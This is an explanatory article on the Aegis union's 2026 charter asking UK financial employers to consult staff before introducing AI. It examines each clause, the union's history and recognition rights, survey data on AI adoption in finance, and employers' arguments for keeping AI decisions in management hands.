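# The Aegis union's demand that workers be heard on AI in the workplace

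## Aegis, its members and the meaning of consultation

In August 2026 Aegis, a small British trade union for finance workers, published a charter asking employers to consult staff before they introduce artificial intelligence (AI). Insurance Post's *Aegis union demands workers be heard at AI workplaces* reported the demand on 21 August, along with a survey in which only 38.5% of members said their employer had consulted or engaged workers beforehand. The demand raises an old question in industrial relations about how much say staff should have when an employer changes the tools they work with.

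### From staff association to union

Aegis dates its founding to 1972, though some reference works give 1971. It began as the Scottish Equitable Staff Association, for employees of one Edinburgh life insurer, and kept a low profile until 1990. Under its general secretary, Ann McIntyre, it then began to form alliances with other unions and staff associations, and its dealings with the company moved towards joint discussion. Scottish Equitable meanwhile became part of Aegon, an insurance group with Dutch roots. The association renamed itself Aegis in the late 1990s, partly to echo Aegon and partly after the aegis of Greek myth, which protects whoever carries it.

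The association later obtained a Certificate of Independence, an official finding that no employer controls it. A union without that certificate cannot use the legal procedure for making an unwilling employer recognise it. In 2008 the association joined the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation that most British unions belong to. When Aegon outsourced some of its functions in August 2012, Aegis changed its structure so that the staff who moved could remain members, and its full-time officers became employees of the union. Two years later the staff unions at Yorkshire Building Society and Skipton Building Society, both lenders owned by their customers, merged into Aegis. The merger extended its membership beyond insurance into mortgages and savings.

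Aegis' *Newsletter Winter 2025* (2025) announced that Brian McDaid had been elected general secretary from January 2026. He succeeded Brian Linn, who had held the post since 2010 and sat on the TUC's General Council for a decade. McDaid and the deputy general secretary, Ania Lomax, both came from the building societies, where each had chaired one of the two staff associations. The newsletter also carried a tribute to Linn from Mike Holliday-Williams, the chief executive of Aegon UK, who called Linn and the union "excellent partners" in a recent consultation on staff pensions. The tribute suggests that the union's relations with Aegon, its oldest employer, are friendlier than the word "demand" implies.

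McDaid, the new general secretary, wants to keep the partnership and add some pressure. In an opening message on the Aegis website, McDaid wrote that the union had to grow from a "service union" into a "member-led, campaigning, organising union", and that partnership "does not mean passivity". McDaid listed the rapid spread of AI and automation among the pressures on members, along with living costs, restructuring and insecurity.

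### Members and employers

The TUC puts Aegis's membership at 4,276, of whom 2,442 are women. The largest British unions have more than a million members. Aegis's *Spring 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that 61% of those who answered a general membership survey had belonged for five years or more, and 11% had joined within the past year. Most respondents had never needed the union's help with a personal problem. Asked whether they felt they had a voice, 48% said yes and 34% said sometimes, but only 13% wanted to become more involved. In practice, a fairly small group of workplace representatives and officers speaks for the rest of the membership.

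Two published lists of the union's employers differ. The older one, on Aegis' *Recognition agreement* page, names Aegon UK, Origen Financial Services, Aegon Global Technologies Europe, Kames Capital, the Yorkshire group, Skipton Building Society and Computershare Loan Services. The TUC's list, which is recent enough to name McDaid, keeps Aegon UK, Origen and the two building societies and adds Aegon Asset Management, Enterprise Technologies, Pepper Advantage and Atos UK, an IT and outsourcing company. At least one difference is only a change of name, since Kames Capital became Aegon Asset Management in 2020. Pepper Advantage administers loans for lenders, as Computershare Loan Services did, and has probably replaced it on the list.

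Aegis's position at Origen, a financial advice business within Aegon, is less clear. A leaflet from another finance union, NGSU (2024), described an agreement that made NGSU the sole bargaining agent for Aegon staff working at Aegon Financial Planning at Origen. Aegis may well have members there, but it cannot bargain for that group. The TUC's heading, "employers represented", is a looser term than recognition.

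Aegis's core branches are Aegon, Yorkshire, Skipton and the Computershare mortgage business, the four named in its newsletter at the end of 2024 (Aegis, 2024). Aegon is the only insurer among them, and much of its business is pensions. The demand reached insurers through their trade press, but the union's presence in insurance is essentially limited to one company.

### What recognition gives a union

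A recognised union is one that an employer has agreed, or been ordered, to bargain with. The union bargains on behalf of a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. The government guide *Employers* describes the process. The union writes to the employer and identifies the employees it wants to represent. The employer then has ten working days to accept the request, reject it, or decline it for now and offer talks. If the employer rejects it, the union may apply for statutory recognition, through which a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, can order the employer to bargain.

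Aegis says that under its agreements, employers accept that it can speak and negotiate for the whole workforce, "not just union members". The agreements also entitle the union to request information, appoint health and safety representatives, recruit, and accompany members to formal hearings. Its representatives get paid time off for union work and training.

Aegis's right to speak for non-members matters for the argument over AI because any deal it reached on new software would apply to them too. A claims handler at Aegon who has never paid a subscription still works under whatever pay deal the union reaches. Such pay deals are routine, and Aegis (2025) reported negotiated rises across all the businesses where it bargains. The union therefore also speaks for people its surveys of members do not reach.

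Aegis also has members at financial firms that do not formally recognise the union, and their position is much weaker. They belong to what Aegis (2024) calls its General Branch. They can get advice, and a representative at a formal meeting, but their employer has no agreement committing it to discuss anything with Aegis collectively.

Even an employer that recognises the union does not automatically have to discuss a new AI system with it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists matters on which an employer must inform and, as appropriate, consult a recognised union. Among them are collective redundancies (planned job cuts above a certain number), transfers of staff to a new employer and, if the union asks, health and safety and training. New technology is not listed separately. It may be covered by one of the other items, for example when it leads to redundancies, but by then the employer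 may have bought it. Beyond that, much depends on the wording of each recognition agreement and on the employer's goodwill.

### What AI does in insurers, pension firms and building societies

The main official count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of responding firms were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The survey had responses from 196 firms, and the regulators warned that changes in who responded and what the survey covered limit comparisons between years.

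The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), a set of recommendations to government, regulators and industry, cites a much lower figure. In a government survey from early 2025, 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy. That survey is older and includes estate agents, and the plan notes that large firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. The regulators' figure is therefore the better guide for staff at a large insurer or building society.

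Insurers are among the heavier users of AI. A January 2026 report from the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, referred to evidence that insurers and international banks had taken up AI the most, according to Insurance Times. It is less clear how deeply insurers use it. In the regulators' 2024 survey, 95% of insurers reported using AI, according to Tech Monitor. Insurance Business' *Majority of UK insurers now running AI in core functions* reported that 55% said it was already integrated into some business functions. The two figures are compatible, because a firm can truthfully say it uses AI when one team is trying out a chatbot.

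The work is mostly clerical. At an insurer, software can read a claim form and attached photographs, flag signs of fraud and decide which handler should see the case. At a pension company, it can pull details out of transfer requests and draft replies to customers, and at a building society it can check the payslips and bank statements behind a mortgage application. Aegis's campaign page, *AI Starts with Workers*, lists similar technologies that its members encounter: automation, customer service tools, document processing and "workplace systems".

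Much of this still leaves a person in charge. The regulators asked about AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, and 105 firms answered that part of the survey. DIGIT reported that 80% of them had deployed agents, most often to support human decisions. About 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Agents for office productivity and for writing code were the most common. Some 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and this would rise to 34% if planned deployments went ahead. No more than 9% expected to let agents approve customer outcomes, make payments or execute trades within the coming year.

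How much AI workers encounter also depends heavily on their employer. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported from the same survey that almost half of firms had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all the systems counted. Operations and IT made up about 31% of systems, far more than any other area. Claims handlers, administrators and call-centre staff tend to work in operations.

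Some systems are aimed at the staff themselves. Software that transcribes a customer's call can also score the employee who took it for tone, length or keeping to the script. Using software to assign, monitor, assess or discipline workers is called algorithmic management. In a motion to trade union conferences in 2026, Aegis listed recruitment and performance management among the uses of AI in finance, and said that disabled workers, women, minority ethnic workers and those in customer-facing and administrative jobs are more likely to face such monitoring. The motion gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what worries the union than of how common the practice is.

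### Informing, consultation and negotiation

People on both sides of this dispute use "involving" staff to mean three different things. A home insurer, for example, might consider buying software to sort its claims. The software would read each new claim, estimate its cost and difficulty, pay the simplest ones without human review and pass the rest to handlers in an order it sets. It would also record how long each handler took.

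If the insurer only informs its staff, it decides which product to buy, when the system goes live and who will get training, and then tells them. Handlers can ask questions and prepare. They may also complain, and a sensible manager may listen, but the process gives handlers no formal say in the purchase, the settings or the targets.

Consultation means that the insurer asks handlers for their views while the plan can still change, and considers those views before it decides. Handlers know things that a purchasing team may not. For example, a burst pipe that looks cheap on the form can have ruined the floor, so they might ask for a lower limit on automatic payments. Once the software takes the easy claims, handlers are left with the difficult ones, and a daily target that suited the old mix of work is no longer fair. They might also ask the insurer to keep the timings out of disciplinary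 cases. Management makes the final decision and may accept all of these requests or none of them.

In a negotiation, the insurer and the union must agree on a text. The handlers' requests could then become terms of the agreement, such as a new daily target, a higher grade for people who now do only complex work, or retraining for anyone the software displaces. The union can refuse to sign, which gives it bargaining power, but it cannot veto the software. An employer that cannot reach agreement may decide to go ahead despite the dispute.

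Agreements of this kind exist in European banking. In Social Europe's *Putting People at the Heart of the AI Revolution in Finance* (2026), the labour researchers Diletta Porcheddu and Sara Prosdocimi cite Spain's national collective agreement for banks, which guarantees that no algorithm makes the final decision on a worker's activity and career. They also describe a standing committee on digital change at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, where the company and unions discuss technology continuously. Both arrangements were negotiated, but as a minimum Porcheddu and Prosdocimi ask only that worker representatives be "not just informed but actively consulted" on the design and use of AI.

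When staff hear of a plan largely determines whether they can be consulted at all, and they need to hear earlier if the software is bought in. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the regulators' survey, and 53% of those that firms rated as most important. Wraight reported that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. An insurer without that knowledge may be unable to tell its handlers how the software ranks claims, even if it wants to. Before signing the contract, it can put their questions to the supplier or choose another product. Afterwards, changing the scoring may cost extra or be impossible.

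In the charter in *AI Starts with Workers* (2026), Aegis asks employers to "engage, consult and, where appropriate, negotiate" before deciding to introduce AI that is likely to affect staff materially. "Consult" and "negotiate" have fairly settled meanings, but "engage" does not. The 38.5% figure from the members' survey also combines workers whose employer "consulted" them with those whose employer "engaged" them. An insurer that briefed its claims handlers a week before a new system went live could say it had engaged them, but it would not have consulted them.

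## What Aegis asked employers to do in August 2026

Aegis opens its charter by accepting that AI can bring "genuine benefits", such as less repetitive work and better services, and adds that its members see these opportunities too. The union is not asking employers to hold back from AI, but it objects to the way they introduce it, writing that technological change "must not be done to workers".

Aegis gave more of its reasoning in a motion it wrote for trade union conferences in spring 2026. It argued that employers often present AI as a neutral tool for efficiency, while its use is already reshaping "workplace culture, power and job security". For example, whoever configures the home insurer's claims software decides how many claims a handler should finish in a day, which claims count as difficult and how much a manager can see of each person's work. Handlers could argue with these rules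 if a manager announced them in a meeting, but when the rules are settings in a program, they may not even know that someone chose them. In the motion, Aegis called this "the transfer of managerial power into opaque systems" that workers cannot understand or challenge.

If that is right, a chance to complain afterwards is worth little, because by then the employer has paid for the system and perhaps promised savings to its board. Aegis also makes a simpler fairness argument on its campaign page, that staff who have to work with a system "should have a voice in how it is implemented". In the union's summer survey, 85% of respondents said AI or other new technology was already coming into their area of work, and more than eight in ten were concerned about the effect on their jobs.

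The spring motion also claimed that employers frequently introduce AI without meaningful consultation. Aegis gave no figures for this at the time, but the survey later provided some, and the case for the charter relies heavily on them.

### From a Congress motion to a charter

Aegis had been raising AI with other unions since at least 2023. That year, Aegis' deputy general secretary, Fiona Steele, spoke in support of a motion on AI at the TUC Congress, the annual meeting where member unions set the federation's policy. In the speech, published as Aegis' *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2023), she said that AI could significantly reshape financial services and that the union would make sure its members were informed and prepared.

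Two years later Aegis submitted its own motion to the TUC, *Motion 66 Artificial intelligence and worker security in the finance sector*, with five demands. Aegis wanted the TUC to lobby for regulation of AI in finance, including compulsory assessments of its effect on employment, and to insist that employers consult unions before implementing AI. It also wanted a plan for retraining and redeployment, union seats on the industry's AI ethics bodies, and training to help union representatives negotiate. Some of the supporting evidence was thin. The motion cited a 2017 forecast that automation could affect around 230,000 finance jobs worldwide by 2025. The forecast period was nearly over when the Congress met in September 2025, but Aegis did not say whether the forecast had come true.

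Unions that submit similar motions to Congress often merge them into a single text, called a composite. The TUC's *Congress 2025 Final Agenda* (2025) paired Aegis's motion with the general union Community's motion and an amendment to it from the shopworkers' union Usdaw. Community moved the combined text, Aegis seconded it and Congress carried it. All five of Aegis's demands appear almost unchanged in the TUC's *C11 AI and the future world of work, including finance sector* (Composite 11). Community and Usdaw added other points, including equality impact assessments before employers introduce AI and protection for young people's routes into work.

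Aegis' *Winter 2025 Newsletter* (2025) summed up the message of Congress as "AI must enhance work, not replace it", a line that is not in Aegis's own motion and presumably came from Community. The newsletter also listed talks with employers on the ethical use of AI among the union's next steps. Aegis needed those talks because a carried motion commits the TUC to campaign but places no duty on employers.

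In 2026 the Scottish Trades Union Congress (STUC), a separate federation, similarly combined five motions into Composite P. The text, which appears in the STUC's *AI & Workplace Protection* (2026), covers subjects ranging from hospital imaging to actors' digital replicas. The civil service union PCS proposed the composite, the communications union CWU seconded it, and Aegis was one of six supporting unions. The official record of decisions (STUC, 2026) lists it as carried.

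Although PCS moved the composite, Aegis evidently wrote the part about finance. The sentence on the uses of AI in financial services closely follows the spring motion, and all five of that motion's demands reappear almost word for word. The first is a campaign for AI in financial services to be subject to "meaningful union consultation and collective bargaining". Other parts of Composite P go well beyond anything Aegis itself has proposed. The STUC text calls for a complete ban on automated management of people and states that workers should oppose AI that does not improve their lives and long-term prospects. Aegis put its name to the whole composite, but neither idea is in the charter, which is the better guide to what it wants from employers.

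The union surveyed its members in July and August 2026. On 20 August its campaign page showed the results and two demands, one to employers and one for a change in the law, but not yet the charter. The next day, Insurance Post reported the charter's launch, leading with the finding that 40% of surveyed members had not been consulted by their employers about AI. By 26 August, Aegis had added the charter to the page, with a form for members who want to "win the charter" at their own workplace.

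### Consultation before the decision

Clause 1 matters most because it sets when staff are consulted. An employer that signed the Aegis charter would consult the union and its workers "before decisions are made to introduce AI", and again before significantly changing how it uses existing AI. Aegis adds that this should happen "while proposals can still be influenced". The home insurer would therefore have to talk to its handlers while it was still comparing products. If it usually announces new systems a month before they go live, it would have to involve staff much earlier.

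The duty applies only to AI that is "reasonably expected to have a material impact" on staff, on how they work or on what happens to their jobs. The word "reasonably" helps the union, since an employer could not escape the duty by failing to think about the consequences. "Material" gives the employer some room, because Aegis does not define it and the employer will usually be the first to apply it, before anyone else knows about the plan. Claims-sorting software plainly qualifies, but a writing assistant that tidies up emails probably does not, unless the insurer then expects each handler to answer a third more emails.

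Trials may be the biggest gap in the clause. An insurer could test a product on six handlers for three months and fairly argue that the trial has no material impact on its workforce. If the trial goes well, the managers who ran it will want to buy the product, and will have nearly decided to do so before any consultation starts. Aegis could have prevented this by naming trials and purchasing in the clause. The unions behind Composite P did so for health and social care, where, according to the STUC, they want compulsory early consultation in the "procurement, piloting, and deployment" of AI.

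The rule on significant changes covers systems that employers put to new uses. Under clause 1, a building society that bought software to transcribe customers' calls would have to consult again if, a year later, it switched on a feature that scores the employee. It is harder to say whether a change made by a supplier counts as significant. If the supplier replaces the model inside a claims product, the insurer is still using the product as before, but the new model may rank claims differently and so change the handlers' work.

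The duty to negotiate applies only "where appropriate", and Aegis does not say who decides that. A sensible reading is that the employer would negotiate over AI's effects on matters it already bargains about, such as pay, and consult on the rest. But an employer could decide that negotiation was never appropriate, and nothing in the charter would settle the disagreement.

The employer would keep the final decision, as in any consultation. Aegis does not set a minimum consultation period, list the information an employer must provide, or ask for written reasons when an employer rejects a suggestion. A company could probably satisfy the demand's wording with one early meeting and some slides.

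### Jobs, human decisions and monitoring

Clause 2, on jobs, asks employers to use AI to improve working lives, remove repetitive tasks and help people work more effectively. These aims can conflict. A handler who spends most of the day on simple claims would lose most of the job if AI took over the repetitive tasks. To address this, where AI "could significantly change roles, skills or workforce numbers", the clause would require the employer to engage with the union at the earliest possible stage and explore alternatives to job losses, including redeployment and retraining.

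"Could" sets a lower threshold than the reasonable expectation in clause 1, so these talks ought to start sooner. "Explore" is weaker, because it commits the employer only to look for alternatives, which it may not find. Aegis does not ask for a ban on compulsory redundancies, and the clause's heading, that AI should support workers and "not simply replace them", allows for some replacement.

The clause offers little to people the employer has not yet hired. In the spring newsletter, Aegis had described entry-level roles as a traditional way into financial services and among those most at risk from AI. A representative from Yorkshire Building Society wrote in the same newsletter that the coming campaign would also cover the effect on school leavers and graduates, but the charter does not mention them. If an insurer stopped recruiting trainees but made nobody redundant, it would still have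 to engage with Aegis, because its workforce numbers would change. However, redeployment and retraining would not help the people it would otherwise have hired.

Under clause 3, a person must remain responsible for important decisions about workers or customers, and employers should not base such decisions solely on an AI system's output. Aegis lists recruitment, performance, promotion, discipline and redundancy as areas that particularly need "meaningful human oversight". Workers must also be able to understand, question and challenge decisions in which AI played a part.

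On paper, a manager who approves every recommendation the software makes has made each decision personally, so none was made "solely" by software. Aegis presumably included "meaningful" to rule this out, but it gives no test, such as whether the manager has the time and authority to overrule the system. It also leaves unclear which decisions about customers are "important". An insurer could say that paying small claims automatically is not an important decision, but it could hardly say so about refusing to pay for a ruined kitchen.

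The right to understand a decision may be the hardest part of clause 3 to deliver. An employer that knows little about the software it bought cannot explain to a claims handler why the software scored their work as slow. It would have to get the explanation from the supplier or stop using the score.

Clause 4 covers surveillance, and parts of it are stricter than clause 1. Employers would be open about where and why they use AI to monitor, analyse or assess staff. They would also consult Aegis before introducing or significantly changing technology that "can monitor or assess workers" in ways that could materially affect them. This applies to any technology with that capability, whatever the employer intends, so it would arguably cover the building society's transcription software from the start, even with the scoring feature switched off. Aegis also uses "consulted" here without the looser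 "engage". The clause refers to technology in general, so it would include older monitoring software that involves no AI.

The limits on monitoring itself are less clear. Aegis says employers should not use AI to create "excessive, intrusive or unjustified surveillance, automated performance management or unreasonable productivity expectations". If the first three adjectives apply only to surveillance, this rules out automated performance management altogether, and a call centre that already ranks its staff by software would have to stop if it signed. If they apply to the whole list, an employer may automate performance management as long as it is not excessive or unjustified. The spring motion opposed only "unfair performance management", which suggests that Aegis intended the milder reading.

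### Training, fairness and a share of the gains

Clause 5 asks employers to give workers the training and paid time "necessary to understand and work confidently alongside new technology". The training should cover how to operate AI systems, their limitations and risks, and when a person ought to step in. This supports clause 3, because a handler who has never learned how the software goes wrong can't effectively challenge it. Employers would also work with Aegis to identify how roles are changing and give staff "genuine opportunities" to reskill and progress.

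It is easy to check whether employers give paid time for training, because a building society either releases its mortgage administrators for a day's course or tells them to watch the videos at home. It is harder to check whether they give enough, because Aegis sets no number of hours and does not say who decides how much is "necessary". Even a genuine opportunity to reskill does not guarantee a job afterwards.

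Clause 6 is headed "AI must be fair, transparent and safe", but the text below it repeats clause 5, on training, word for word. This looks like a copying error. The document is marked "v1", and its file name still contains "Final draft". The published charter therefore has no specific commitments on fairness or safety under that heading, though clauses 3 and 4 contain some on transparency. An employer that signed this version would not have to test a recruitment tool for bias or check whether a new system was safe.

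The gap matters because bias was one of the union's main complaints. In the spring motion, Aegis said employers' safeguards against bias were insufficient. Composite 11, which Aegis seconded, called for compulsory equality impact assessments. The missing clause may have contained a similar demand, but nobody outside the union can know. The campaign page still linked to the faulty version on 22 September, and Aegis does not appear to have published a corrected one since.

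Clause 7, on money, is the loosest of the seven. Where AI brings significant productivity improvements or savings, the benefits "should not flow solely to shareholders or senior executives". A company that gave staff even a small visible share would meet that standard. In the next sentence, "Aegis believes" that workers who help an organisation adopt new technology should share in the benefits through better jobs, skills, conditions, working time and reward. This is the union's opinion and does not commit the employer to anything. The wording could also leave out people who lost their jobs to the technology, and it contains no formula for measuring or dividing the gains.

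Aegis wants more than clause 7 suggests. The TUC's *Motion 70 The future of financial services*, which Aegis submitted for the 2026 Congress, includes calls for "fair profit-sharing" and for action on excessive executive pay. An employer might accept clause 7 as a general principle and still resist both. In practice, Aegis would have to seek a share of the gains in its ordinary pay talks, where it already has the right to bargain.

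### A voluntary commitment and a proposed law

On its campaign page, Aegis asks the employers that recognise it to engage with it now, voluntarily. It also plans to campaign nationally for legislation "requiring employers to engage recognised trade unions before implementing new technology". An employer could reasonably agree to engage voluntarily but oppose the law, for instance because it trusts Aegis but does not want a court or tribunal judging its purchasing decisions.

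The proposed law would reach further than the charter in some respects. It would bind every employer with a recognised union, including those that deal with other unions and those that would never sign anything voluntarily. It would also apply to all new technology, whereas clause 1 covers only AI with a material impact. Read literally, the proposal would require a bank to engage its union before replacing its printers. Aegis has published only this one-line summary, and a bill would need a threshold for which changes count.

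The legal demand is weaker than clause 1 on timing. Under clause 1, employers consult before they decide to introduce AI. The law, as Aegis describes it, would require them to engage before they implement the technology, which could be months after they have chosen a product and signed the contract. An insurer could comply by holding a briefing shortly before launch. Composite 11 also refers to consultation before "implementation", so this may simply be the phrase unions are used to. If Aegis wants the law to secure what clause 1 describes, the law will have to require consultation before the decision to introduce AI.

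Neither demand would do much for workers whose employer recognises no union, such as the members of Aegis's General Branch. The proposed law would not apply to them, and the voluntary request goes only to employers that already deal with Aegis. The charter reaches further, because Aegis addresses it to employers across financial services. But a firm that signed it would be agreeing to consult a union it does not recognise, and few such firms are likely to make AI the first subject on which they do so.

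### The talks with employers

The campaign timetable sets aside August to December 2026 for engagement with employers. That period is almost over, and Aegis has not publicly named any employer that has signed or replied to the charter. No employer appears to have announced a response either. Insurance Post tagged its report with Zurich Insurance's name, but the tag is not evidence that the company has taken a position.

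The silence is only weak evidence about the talks themselves. Aegis deals with Aegon, Yorkshire and Skipton regularly, and a union on good terms with an employer may prefer to raise AI in a routine meeting. But Aegis would have good reason to publicise a signature, so probably no employer had signed by late August, when the campaign page was last updated, and there has been no evidence of a signature since.

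Aegis has had some success with a voluntary charter before. In 2025 it launched a Neurodiversity Charter with eight commitments, covering areas such as staff awareness, workplace adjustments and inclusive recruitment. At the end of that year Aegis reported that "a growing number of employers" already backed it, but did not name them in the announcement. Those commitments fit easily alongside the diversity policies that most large financial firms have. To follow clause 1 of the AI charter, though, the same firms would have to show a union their purchasing plans before deciding what to buy.

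## The case for leaving decisions about AI to employers

Employers' organisations rarely argue for excluding staff from AI projects, and several recommend involving them, but they resist a fixed obligation to consult a union before each decision. They argue that managers know the business, carry the responsibility and already have good commercial reasons to listen to staff, so a formal procedure would mostly add delay.

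### What employers want from AI

In spring 2025 Acas, the public body that advises on workplace relations, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,015 senior decision-makers in British businesses. YouGov asked them for the most important benefit AI could bring to the workplace, and 35% chose higher productivity. A competitive edge was chosen by 12%, new knowledge by 11%, getting more work done with fewer staff by 11% and cost savings by 10%. Another 11% saw no benefit.

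Employers could fairly cite this as a sign that few of them see AI mainly as a way to cut jobs. But each respondent could name only one benefit, and someone who chose productivity may also have wanted a smaller workforce. A firm can raise productivity by doing more work with the same staff or the same work with fewer. A later survey by CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, dealt with jobs more directly and found that one in six UK employers expected AI to shrink their workforce, according to National Technology News' *1 in 6 UK employers expect AI to ‘shrink’ workforce, finds CIPD*.

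Companies usually describe their own plans as good for staff. In June 2026 the insurance and pensions group Legal & General (L&G) announced a three-year agreement with Microsoft, under which it will "continue to deploy" Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to all 10,000 employees worldwide (L&G, 2026). L&G said this would reduce administrative tasks and leave employees more time for customers. It did not mention consulting staff, but a company would not normally describe such talks in a press release about a supplier contract. L&G is not on either published list of Aegis's employers.

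Karen Dewar, NatWest's chief data and analytics officer, told MPs in June that the bank had made AI tools available to all 60,000 of its staff (transcript in Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). She said automatic summaries of client meetings had saved 220 relationship managers 72.5% of the time they spent taking notes. When an MP asked whether the bank would now reduce the team, Dewar replied that it had no intention of changing the team's make-up, and said the same of its corporate and retail banking.

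Lloyds Banking Group gave a similar example in the *AI Skills Report*, by a working group of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a large employers' federation. The bank's in-house search tool, Athena, cut the time staff spent looking for information by two-thirds. Members of the working group also said that few businesses were seeing large-scale redundancies, although firms were gradually redefining some roles and phasing out others.

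Aegis also expects AI to bring benefits and would not dispute most of this. But it replies that staff cannot hold an employer to a statement of good intentions. Dewar told MPs about NatWest's present plans, which the bank could change at the next budget.

### Responsibility for the result

In a July 2026 letter to the new minister for AI, the Institute of Directors, which represents company directors, described its members as the people "responsible for making decisions about AI adoption, governance and investment" (Geldart and Young, 2026). It asked the government to speed up responsible adoption, strengthen the systems for checking that AI is safe to use, and help businesses and workers adapt.

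The employers' best argument of principle is probably that the people who will answer for a decision should make it, which seems reasonable. If an insurer's software wrongly refuses claims, the regulator will pursue the insurer and its senior managers. If the software wastes £5 million, the owners lose the money. A union answers to its members, and it does not have to explain to a regulator why the insurer chose a poor product or bought a good one a year late.

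Dewar made a version of this argument to the Business and Trade Committee, saying it was NatWest's "accountability" to adopt AI responsibly. The bank asks whether it should use a system at all, whether the system works, and whether it still works after launch. The first question involves an ethics panel. Whether staff have been consulted is not a separate question, although the people who use a system every day could help answer all three.

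The union replies that consultation leaves the final decision with management. Some stronger proposals would do so too. The UK government's *Workplace monitoring technologies consultation*, which began in July 2026, includes an option that would make employers consult and negotiate over software that monitors staff. Even then, the government says, employers would "remain responsible for operational decisions".

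This answers the argument against consultation, but not against negotiation. An insurer might accept a lower daily target for claims handlers to get the union's signature, and its managers would still have to explain any backlog to the regulator. Aegis asks for negotiation only "where appropriate", so an employer would want to know what that covers before signing.

Being responsible for the work also does not mean that managers know how it is done. Kayur Rughani of the consultancy Accenture told the same hearing about a strictly regulated customer-service team that had received software to write up its calls. Staff began comparing the automatic notes with their own and combining the two, which took them twice as long. Managers noticed only when the delay appeared in the performance figures, though the staff presumably knew about the problem within days. Rughani blamed poor training.

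### Tools that change every few months

Dewar told MPs that the choice of AI models "improves every month". Rughani said that a different tool could be the most popular in six months, and that every piece of software his clients already owned now came with an AI "bolt-on". Under these conditions, an employer's plans might never be both settled enough to consult on and still open to change.

The UK government has set out the practical objections to consulting staff on monitoring software more fully than any employers' group has. In late July 2026 the CBI was still asking members to help shape its response (*Tell us how new workplace monitoring rules could affect your business*, 2026). The government points out that existing consultation procedures mostly suit one-off events such as redundancies. Monitoring software often arrives through pilots, updates and gradual extensions, so it may be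 unclear which step should trigger consultation. Repeated rounds could become hard for employers and staff representatives to manage, and the time they take might put firms off useful technology.

The same problem would arise with the home insurer's claims software. Its supplier might improve the model in March and add a fraud score in May. By July the insurer might trust the software enough to let it pay larger claims automatically. If each change required a month of consultation, the insurer would spend three months of the year consulting, while a rival without a union could make the same changes immediately.

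Aegis's "material impact" threshold is a partial answer. The March update would not need consultation if the handlers' work stayed the same, nor would most routine updates. But the employer would usually judge the impact first, and small changes can add up. If the insurer raised the limit for automatic payments by £50 every month, no single rise would look material, yet after a year the handlers might have lost most of their simple claims. A standing committee like the one at Intesa Sanpaolo could track such changes without an argument over each, but the charter does not provide for a committee of this kind.

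However, large financial firms are slow to make the initial purchase of an AI system. Rughani described a project at a big financial services company where the business case took nine months to be approved and the first phase then took three months. This is only one example, but a firm that spends nine months on approval could consult its staff for four weeks during that time without delaying the project. The speed objection is therefore weak against talks before a major purchase, though it remains strong against separate talks on every update.

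Cost is a related objection, especially for small firms. According to CIPD's *AI and technology in the workplace*, only 20% of small and medium-sized businesses call regulatory compliance a priority, compared with 32% of larger ones. Many small firms have no dedicated personnel staff, and many organisations have little experience of dealing with unions. The Institute of Directors' *The rush to adopt AI poses significant risks to the economy* says directors' most pressing question is often "How do we stay afloat?"

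The CBI (2026) objected on similar grounds to a separate plan to give unions weekly access to workplaces, which it said risked disruption "with little benefit for workers". But the employers that recognise Aegis already have managers who deal with it regularly, so consulting it on AI would mean extra meetings within an existing relationship. The cost argument is much stronger against a duty on every employer than against the voluntary commitment Aegis is asking for.

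### Plans that firms would rather keep quiet

Aegis wants employers to consult workers before deciding to introduce AI, when the plans may be most commercially sensitive. Managers at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, are still working out how much they stand to gain from moving early. The Lloyd's Market Association interviewed industry leaders for its *AI Adoption Toolkit 2026* (2026) and found "no consensus" on an ideal approach to AI. One unresolved question was whether there were incentives to being a first mover. If there are, an insurer that tells hundreds of people about its plans risks giving rivals time to catch up.

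Early disclosure could also weaken the insurer in talks with suppliers. A software company that hears it is the only one left on the shortlist has little reason to cut its price. Firms also drop many ideas, so an insurer that consulted on every serious proposal could frighten its claims handlers about job losses that never happen.

A union could reply that it does not need the most sensitive details. To comment on the claims software, representatives would need to know which tasks it would do, what it would record about staff and how targets might change, but not its price or supplier. They could agree to keep this information confidential, as they often do when an employer is planning redundancies. Aegis's charter has no confidentiality clause, and an employer could reasonably ask for one.

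However, a representative who cannot discuss a confidential plan with the claims handlers cannot find out what they think of it, and their knowledge of the work is much of what consultation is supposed to provide. For the most secret projects, the employer may have to begin by consulting a few representatives and bring in other staff once it has a shortlist.

Many AI projects are not secret. L&G announced its Copilot plans to the press, with a quotation from Microsoft's UK chief executive. Employers have a stronger case for keeping quiet about a new method of pricing insurance, or a plan to merge two claims centres, than about an office assistant that everyone will soon have.

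### Asking staff directly

Employers can also hear from staff without going through a union. Most members of the CBI working group preferred to pilot a system, test it and then expand it, rather than launch it everywhere at once. They reported that morale and adoption were highest when businesses involved employees directly in deciding which parts of their jobs AI could support. They warned that imposing automation from above could damage trust. The CBI's *Our response to the TUC's AI at work report* (2021) had also said that businesses must engage employees closely.

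Smaller employers have reported the same experience. Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses told the Business and Trade Committee that firms which engaged their staff in adopting AI were much more likely to increase their revenue significantly. Better-run firms may be more likely both to involve their staff and to grow, but Wilson's evidence still gives owners a reason to try involving theirs.

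Direct methods can reach everyone, including people at firms with no union, whom Aegis's demands largely leave out. The UK government accepts that direct engagement may be more appropriate where staff have no formal representation. A pilot can also uncover problems that nobody would think of in a meeting. For example, handlers who have used the claims software for a month will know whether it processes burst-pipe claims correctly.

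On the other hand, the employer chooses who takes part in the pilot, writes the survey questions and decides whether to publish the answers. A handler may not want to tell a manager that the software is bad if that manager chose it and writes the handler's appraisal. A union representative can raise the complaint without naming anyone.

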